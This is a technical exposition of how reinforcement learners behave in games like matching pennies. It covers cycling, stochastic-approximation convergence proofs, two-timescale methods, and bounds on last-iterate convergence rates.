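The theorem for matching pennies covers games that have a single, mixed Nash equilibrium and no outcome that gives both players more than they earn at that equilibrium. Matching pennies has no such outcome because the two payoffs always add up to 1. Wunder and colleagues also show, again in a proof sketch, that play never converges when such an outcome exists. Their example is a game between a parent, who can spoil or punish, and a child, who can behave or misbehave. The parent's payoff comes first.

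| | Child behaves | Child misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent spoils** | 1, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Parent punishes** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

The best replies form a cycle, as in matching pennies. A spoiled child does better to misbehave, the parent does better to punish a misbehaving child, a punished child does better to behave, and the parent does better to spoil a child who behaves. In the only equilibrium, the parent spoils half the time and the child behaves two thirds of the time, for expected payoffs of 0.67 to the parent and 1.5 to the child.

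Both players receive more than their equilibrium rewards when the parent spoils a well-behaved child. As their estimates fall towards the equilibrium values, both players eventually favour this outcome. Their estimates then rise away from the equilibrium until the child explores and finds that misbehaving gives a reward of 3. The parent turns to punishment, the estimates fall again, and the cycle repeats. In the simulation, the players oscillated periodically and received about 2 and 1.2 per round, so both did better than if they had converged.

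### Averages that hide the cycle

Gomes and Kowalczyk ran ε-greedy learners on a game with the same circular incentives and an equilibrium where both players choose each action with probability one half. One player receives 2, 3, 4 and 1 in the four outcomes and the other receives 3, 1, 2 and 4. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their equations predicted continuing cycles. The median estimates over 5,000 runs flattened out, as if the learners had converged, but individual runs cycled much as predicted. The runs switched at slightly different times, so their cycles drifted out of step and cancelled out in the median.

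This game also meets the conditions of the convergence theorem of Wunder and colleagues, because no outcome gives both players more than the 2.5 they earn at the equilibrium. The theorem concerns infinitely small steps and the very long run, while the runs of Gomes and Kowalczyk lasted 400 rounds, or 40 time units, with steps a thousand times as large as those Wunder and colleagues used. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a single surprising reward moves an estimate by about 0.1 or more. When the estimates are nearly tied, that is enough to change which action is favoured, and the probability of the previously favoured action drops from 0.95 to 0.05, however close the estimates are to the equilibrium.

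### Tables and neural networks

Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared sampled learners with the replicator equation in matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1. Q-learners with a table and softmax choice followed the equation's flow when the learning rate was small enough, as did a policy-gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities directly. Deep Q-learners, which replace the table with a neural network, did not follow the flow. Their play moved in widening cycles under softmax choice and stayed near a closed loop under ε-greedy choice.

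They also measured how irregular the deep learners were. Over eight random seeds, the largest Lyapunov exponent in matching pennies was 0.039. By their own criteria a positive value is evidence of chaos, but they interpreted the result as cycling. Their correlation dimension of 1.15 supports that interpretation, since the dimension is about 0 for a fixed point and 1 for a closed loop. The exponent is weak evidence in any case, because they estimated it from single noisy runs. They found moments when the learners were in nearly the same position and measured how quickly the later play diverged. Random rewards and random training samples make play diverge even when the underlying motion is regular.

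Cycling in matching pennies died down as the discount factor $\gamma$ approached 1, the opposite of what happened in the Prisoner's Dilemma of Goll and colleagues. The four-variable model does not predict this, because $\gamma$ cancels near the even mix, but that model has softmax choice and no network. The deep learners came to rest when the final exploration rate was zero and cycled when it was small but positive. At higher rates the cycles shrank and became noisier.

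## Convergence proofs for learners that see only sampled rewards

A Q-learner with a constant learning rate never settles, because every win or loss changes one of its estimates. Proving that sampled strategies converge to a point, rather than keep fluctuating near it, requires a learning rate that falls over time. Watkins and Dayan proved convergence this way for a single agent, but their proof also requires fixed true values, and these change when the opponent is learning. The proofs for two learners instead compare the noisy updates with a differential equation.

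### How a noisy update follows a smooth equation

Statisticians call the method stochastic approximation. Leslie (2004), in the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement learning in games*, sets it out for learners of this kind. Let $\theta_n$ stand for all the players' estimates after round $n$. Each round changes them by

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + \alpha_n\big[F(\theta_n) + U_{n+1}\big]$$

where $F$ is the average change given the current strategies and $U$ is noise that averages zero. Without the noise, this is the usual way to solve $\dot\theta = F(\theta)$ on a computer with a step of $\alpha_n$. Round $n$ therefore moves the players forward by $\alpha_n$ units of time on the equation's clock.

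The learning rates usually have to satisfy two conditions:

$$\sum_n \alpha_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n \alpha_n^2 < \infty$$

The first condition, that the step sizes have an infinite sum, lets the players get from any start to any limit. The second, that their squares have a finite sum, keeps the total variance of the noise finite. A step size of $1/n$ satisfies both, while $1/n^2$ falls too fast and $1/\sqrt n$ too slowly. Leslie quotes a version of the theorem that also allows $1/\sqrt n$ if the noise is bounded, as it is with payoffs of 1 and 0.

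When the learning rate has fallen to $\alpha$, one unit of the equation's time takes about $1/\alpha$ rounds. Each round adds noise proportional to $\alpha$, and the sum of $n$ independent errors typically grows like $\sqrt n$, so the noise over the whole unit is proportional to $\sqrt\alpha$. Suppose the equation has one rest point and its solutions halve their distance to it in every unit of time. If the noise adds at most $e$ per unit, a distance $d$ becomes at most $d/2 + e$, and in the long run the distance is at most $2e$. As $\alpha$ falls to zero, so does $e$, and the distance therefore goes to zero with probability one.

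The argument fails without the pull towards the rest point, because nothing corrects the errors on neutral orbits and they can move the players from one loop to another. A theorem Michel Benaïm published in 1999 shows that a noisy run can settle only in a region where following the equation, with arbitrarily small jumps allowed, leads from each point back to itself. In matching pennies with exploration, the even mix is the only such region. Without exploration, every point lies on a closed loop and meets this condition, so the theorem does not determine where the players end up.

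### Individual Q-learning in games with one state

Leslie and Collins (2005), in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, applied the method to softmax learners that see only their own rewards. A player who takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and gets reward $r$ updates one estimate:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \frac{\alpha_n}{\pi(a)}\,\big[r - Q(a)\big]$$

Kaisers and Tuyls later used this division by probability in frequency-adjusted Q-learning. On average, every estimate therefore follows $\dot Q_a = r_a - Q_a$, as in the equations with exploration.

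The convergence proof must handle initial estimates that no strategy of the opponent could produce. In matching pennies, heads and tails earn $q$ and $1-q$, which add up to 1, but a player may start with estimates of 0.9 and 0.8. Their sum $S$ follows $\dot S = 1 - S$, so it approaches 1 exponentially. Leslie shows that such inconsistencies also decay exponentially in every two-player zero-sum game. The remaining motion converges to the quantal response equilibrium, so the sampled strategies do too, with probability one. This equilibrium is the even mix in matching pennies, but in other games constant exploration biases it away from the Nash equilibrium.

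The proof in the thesis assumes that the estimates stay bounded, but dividing the step size by a small probability can violate this assumption. At $\alpha_n = 0.1$ and $\pi(a) = 0.01$, a single update would move the estimate by ten times its error. Capping the ratio $\alpha_n/\pi(a)$ at 1 solves the problem. Since no probability falls below 0.0067 at $\beta = 5$, the cap has no effect after about 150 rounds with $\alpha_n = 1/n$.

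With this rate, roughly $\ln n$ units of time have passed after $n$ rounds, so the learners approach the even mix slowly. At $\beta = 5$, a turn around the even mix takes 2.5 units of time, during which $n$ grows twelvefold, so a pair that completes one turn at round 1,000 completes the next at about round 12,000. Noise soon contributes more to the distance from the even mix than the starting point does. Near the even mix, noise and exploration balance when a log-ratio is typically about $\beta/\sqrt n$. After 10,000 rounds that is 0.05, which puts the probability of heads about 0.01 away from one half.

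The theorem does not cover ordinary Q-learners, which do not divide by the probability and therefore follow the four-variable equations of Goll and colleagues. A weaker result applies to them, that a noisy run converges to an attracting rest point with positive probability if it can reach that point's neighbourhood. The even mix attracts nearby pairs at every discount factor, so ordinary Q-learners with falling rates can converge to it, but this does not show that they always do.

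Outside zero-sum games, the same learners can fail to converge. Leslie simulated individual Q-learning in Shapley's game with a temperature of 0.1 and found a limit cycle when both players used the learning rate $(n+100)^{-0.9}$. When one player used $(n+100)^{-0.7}$ instead, the strategies moved towards the equilibrium. The faster player's estimates then stay nearly correct for the slower player's current strategy, which breaks the symmetry behind the cycle.

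### Games with states: fast action values and slow state values

In a game with several states, the value of an action includes what the next state is worth, and that changes as both players learn. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, dealt with this by letting each agent keep two tables. After an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, it updates

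$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \min\Big\{1, \frac{\alpha_c}{\pi(a \mid s)}\Big\}\big[r + \gamma v(s') - q(s,a)\big]$$

$$v(s) \leftarrow v(s) + b_c\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,q(s,a) - v(s)\Big]$$

where $c$ counts the visits to state $s$ so far. The agent chooses actions by softmax from $q$. Both rates fall to zero, but $b_c$ falls faster, so that $b_c/\alpha_c$ goes to zero as well. Rates of $c^{-0.9}$ and $c^{-1}$ will do.

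The state values eventually change so slowly that they are nearly constant while the action values adjust. Each state is then a fixed game with payoffs $r + \gamma v(s')$, and play in it converges much as in the one-state theorem. Because the action values adjust so much faster, they can be treated as already settled whenever the state values change, so each state value moves towards the equilibrium value of the fixed game in its state.

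The difficulty is that the fixed games need not be zero-sum, because each agent keeps its own state values and the two tables need not mirror each other. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent learning in stochastic games*, explain the solution for a related rule, in which the agents observe each other's actions. Let $M$ be the largest mismatch, meaning the largest amount by which the two agents' payoffs in a state fail to cancel. The proof uses the function

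$$\Big[\,\text{sum of the two agents' best-reply values} - \lambda M\Big]_+$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative numbers by zero. While the state values stand still, this function falls to zero if $\lambda > 1$. The agents' two values for a state then add up to at most about $\lambda M$. The next update of the payoffs discounts these values by $\gamma$, so it pulls the mismatch towards something no larger than $\gamma\lambda M$. With $\lambda$ between 1 and $1/\gamma$ the mismatch shrinks to zero. After that the state values follow the method Shapley used in 1953 to compute the value of such games, in which the largest error shrinks by a factor of at least $\gamma$ per update.

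Sayin and colleagues proved two versions of the theorem. If every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions, and the temperature falls to a floor $\epsilon > 0$, the state values end up within a multiple of $\epsilon$ of the equilibrium values. If every sequence of actions has a chance of reaching every state within a fixed number of rounds, the temperature may fall to zero, and the state values converge exactly to the equilibrium values. In both versions, the result about strategies applies to weighted averages of past strategies, not to the current ones.

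Two-state matching pennies satisfies only the weaker condition, because agent 1 can keep the game in one state forever. The general error bound is therefore of little use. With two actions per agent and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is at least about $290\,\epsilon$. At a temperature of 0.2, this is far larger than any possible value.

For this particular game one can do better by hand. As before, let $\Delta$ be the amount by which agent 1 values state B above state A, now according to its slow table. While $\Delta$ stands still, play in each state is a flow in a plane that shrinks every area, so it converges to a single rest point. At these rest points agent 1's log-ratio in state B is exactly minus its log-ratio in state A, and its average reward is the same in both states. If both state values update at the same speed, all that remains on the slow clock is

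$$\dot\Delta = -\Delta$$

The two states become equal in value, and both agents converge to the even mix in each. Unequal numbers of visits change the speed of convergence but not the limit. This holds at every discount factor and every fixed temperature above zero. The actor-critic learners of Geng and colleagues have a fast critic, and the proof that they converge from every start needed an entropy weight above $\gamma/4$. Slow state values remove that requirement because agent 1 cannot react to short-lived differences in value between the states.

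These proofs do not establish how long convergence takes. At rates of $c^{-0.9}$ and $c^{-1}$, the slow table still learns a quarter as fast as the fast one after a million visits to a state. Sayin and colleagues used these rates in 20 simulated runs of a random game with five states, three actions and $\gamma = 0.6$, and the state values converged as predicted.

### Players that learn at different or varying speeds

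Another family of results concerns gradient ascent, in which a player moves its probability of heads in the direction that raises its expected reward. In matching pennies that direction depends on the advantage of heads, so with learning rates $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ and very small steps,

$$\dot p = \eta_1(2q-1), \qquad \dot q = -\eta_2(2p-1)$$

and the quantity $\eta_2(p-\tfrac12)^2 + \eta_1(q-\tfrac12)^2$ never changes. As Singh, Kearns and Mansour showed in 2000, the players circle the equilibrium for ever, although their average rewards converge to the equilibrium reward.

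When the two learning rates differ, the circle becomes an ellipse, and the matcher's swings are $\sqrt{\eta_1/\eta_2}$ times as wide as the mismatcher's. If the matcher's rate is a hundredth of the mismatcher's, its probability of heads stays within 0.05 of the equilibrium value of one half, while the mismatcher's may still swing between 0 and 1.

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved a convergence result of this type for zero-sum games with states, played in episodes. Each player sees the state and its own actions and rewards. The players' policies converge to a min-max equilibrium if the learning rates follow a two-timescale rule, which the paper states is necessary. In matching pennies, the ellipse shows both the benefit and the limit of unequal rates, at least for exact gradients.

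Sayin and colleagues object that unequal learning rates amount to hidden coordination, since the players have to agree on who learns slowly. In their own method, each agent updates two tables at different speeds, so both agents can follow the same rule. Leslie removes the need for agreement in another way, for an actor-critic rule in games with one state. Each player draws the exponent of its falling learning rate at random from a continuous range, so the exponents differ with probability one. If the draws are close together, however, the separation takes very long to appear.

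Under Bowling and Veloso's "win or learn fast" rule, each player uses a low learning rate $\eta_s$ while it is winning and a high rate $\eta_f$ while it is losing. A player is winning when its current strategy earns more against the opponent's current strategy than its equilibrium strategy would. In matching pennies, the matcher is winning when both players favor the same side of the coin, and the mismatcher is winning when they favor opposite sides.

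If the matcher starts at $p = 1/2$ and the mismatcher at $q = 1/2 + d$, both lean towards heads over the next quarter turn. The matcher is therefore winning and learns at the slow rate $\eta_s$, while the mismatcher learns at the fast rate $\eta_f$. The pair moves along an ellipse, and $p$ reaches $1/2 + d\sqrt{\eta_s/\eta_f}$ when $q$ returns to one half. In the next quarter turn the roles are reversed, and the distance from equilibrium shrinks by the same factor again. A full turn multiplies the distance by $(\eta_s/\eta_f)^2$, which is one quarter if players learn twice as fast when losing. If players instead learned faster when winning, the pair would spiral outwards.

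The rule needs more information than the Q-learners have. To compute the gradient, a player must know its own payoffs and the opponent's current strategy. To know whether it is winning, it must also know its own equilibrium strategy, which depends on the opponent's payoffs because it is the mix that makes the opponent indifferent. For sampled rewards, Bowling and Veloso replaced the equilibrium strategy with the player's average past strategy, but did not prove convergence. The ReDVaLeR algorithm likewise assumed that all agents know their parts of the same equilibrium. Banerjee and Peng removed that assumption in its successor by making the learning rate depend explicitly on time.

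### How fast the strategies in play can converge

The theorems so far describe what happens after infinitely many rounds. Recent work quantifies the distance from equilibrium after $t$ rounds, usually by the duality gap, which is the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to their best replies. In matching pennies it equals $|p-\tfrac12| + |q-\tfrac12|$. Last-iterate convergence means that the gap of the strategies actually in play goes to zero, not just the gap of their averages.

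Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, proved that this is harder for players who see only their own payoffs. Averages can approach equilibrium at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$. Strategies in play cannot do better than $t^{-1/4}$ in all games. The proof uses games close to matching pennies, in which the row player has these chances of losing a round:

| | Column player's first action | Column player's second action |
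|---|---|---|
| **Row player's first action** | $2/3 - \varepsilon$ | $1/3 + \varepsilon$ |
| **Row player's second action** | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

The column player's equilibrium is the even mix whatever $\varepsilon$ is. The row player should choose its first action with probability about $1/2 + 1.5\,\varepsilon$, so it has to learn $\varepsilon$ from its own results. But if the column player mixes evenly, both of the row player's actions lose half the time, so it can't learn $\varepsilon$ from them. If the column player is off by $\delta$, then $\varepsilon$ changes the first action's chance of losing by only $2\delta\varepsilon$, which takes on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon)^2$ rounds to detect.

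The row player can learn less as the column player's error shrinks. Suppose both players' errors shrink like $t^{-r}$. After $T$ rounds, the evidence about $\varepsilon$ adds up to about $T \cdot T^{-2r} \cdot T^{-2r} = T^{1-4r}$. This has to be at least of order 1, so $r$ can be at most 1/4.

Fiegel and colleagues also found rules that reach this rate. In one of them, the players draw a shared random number at the start so that they explore in the same rounds. The frequency of these rounds can fall like $1/\sqrt t$, and in all other rounds both players play their best estimate of the equilibrium. Players who can see each other's actions converge faster because they can estimate the whole payoff table. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) proves a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ for them.

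| Game | What a player sees | What converges | Rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Own payoffs | Average strategies | $t^{-1/2}$ | $10^4$ |
| One state | Own payoffs | Strategies in play | $t^{-1/4}$ | $10^8$ |
| One state | Own payoffs, opponent's actions | Strategies in play | $t^{-1/2}$ | $10^4$ |
| Several states | Own payoffs, the state | Strategies in play | $t^{-1/4}$ | $10^8$ |

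The last column leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. In ordinary matching pennies, individual Q-learning eventually approaches the even mix at a rate of about $1/\sqrt n$, faster than the limit of $t^{-1/4}$. It can do so because softmax exploration happens to pull towards the equilibrium of this game. In the games with an unknown $\varepsilon$, the same learners at a fixed temperature would stop at a quantal response equilibrium, and their gap would stay above zero.

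The last row of the table comes from *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026). Earlier convergence rates for games with states were much slower. According to Zhang, Cai and colleagues reached about $t^{-1/9}$ in 2023 for all rounds at once, and Chen and colleagues reached $t^{-1/8}$ in 2024 for the expected gap of the final strategies. Zhang's result also holds for all rounds at once, with probability as close to one as desired. A game with one state is a special case, so the exponent in Zhang's result cannot be improved.

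The algorithm is related to the actor-critic learner. It uses the same TD error, divided by the probability of the chosen action. The state values $w$ stay fixed until every state has supplied at least one sample, then change by a small, capped amount. A separate, faster average tracks what the state values should be. A penalty on small probabilities replaces entropy. The penalty's weight falls over time, but more slowly when the state values lag behind.

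Zhang assumes that under every pair of fixed strategies, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most some number $L$. Two-state matching pennies violates this, since agent 1 can stay in one state forever. If the game is changed so that a fair coin chooses the next state in 10 per cent of rounds, the assumption holds with $L = 20$, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is about $1{,}500\,t^{-1/4}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. It falls below 1, a tenth of the range of possible values, only after about five trillion rounds. The theorem establishes the exponent but does not predict how long a simulation takes.

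Another line of work keeps softmax-like replies and proves convergence without giving a rate. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) gives each agent a fast critic that responds to recent payoffs and a slow one that estimates long-run values. The paper proves convergence to approximate equilibria in two-agent zero-sum games and in games where any number of agents share a reward.

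### Why no simple rule works in every game

In 2003 Hart and Mas-Colell proved a theorem that seems to contradict these convergence proofs. They call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's updates do not depend on the other players' payoff functions. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, restate the result that no deterministic, continuous-time uncoupled rule that stays fixed over time converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even if each game has only one equilibrium.

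In matching pennies, the matcher is indifferent when the mismatcher plays heads with probability $q = 1/2$. The matcher's own equilibrium probability of heads, $p$, depends on the mismatcher's stakes, which the matcher does not know, and every value of $p$ is the equilibrium for some stakes. A rule that must come to rest at the equilibrium in all of these games must therefore leave $p$ unchanged whenever $q = 1/2$. Close to the equilibrium, the rate at which $p$ changes then depends only on $q$, and by the same argument the rate at which $q$ changes depends only on $p$. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium therefore add up to zero, so the distance to it cannot shrink exponentially. The replicator equation without exploration and gradient ascent both have this form, and both circle the equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell used a three-player game, in which eigenvalues that add up to zero force some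 trajectories to move away from the equilibrium.

The theorem concerns rules that must work in every game, so it is consistent with convergence in zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game, the matcher's own payoffs determine the mismatcher's, and therefore the matcher's equilibrium mix, so the matcher loses no information by not knowing the opponent's payoffs. A rule that is designed for zero-sum games, or happens to suit them, can still fail in other games, as individual Q-learning does in Shapley's game.

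The convergent learners also violate conditions of the theorem. Softmax learners with a constant temperature keep moving at $q = 1/2$ unless $p = 1/2$ too, so they miss the Nash equilibrium in games with unequal stakes. If the temperature falls to zero, the learning rule changes over time. A "win or learn fast" player uses its equilibrium strategy, and therefore information about the opponent's payoffs. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong note that procedures with finite memory and random experiments can also bring play close to equilibrium in every finite game, some of them without observing the opponents' actions.

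Optimistic multiplicative weights can converge because each player stores its previous payoffs and extrapolates from them. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, studied a general class of such rules, in which each player has extra internal variables that process its payoffs. They proved that for every finite game with an isolated equilibrium in which all actions have positive probability, some uncoupled rule of this kind converges to that equilibrium from nearby starting points. They then used stochastic approximation to extend the result to players who see only their own sampled payoffs.

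However, the rule has to be chosen to suit the game. Toonsi and Shamma also constructed pairs of games in which any rule that is locally stable at one game's mixed equilibrium is unstable at the other's. Some mixed equilibria can be learned only by rules whose internal variables are unstable on their own, meaning that they would diverge if the payoffs stopped responding to the player's strategy.
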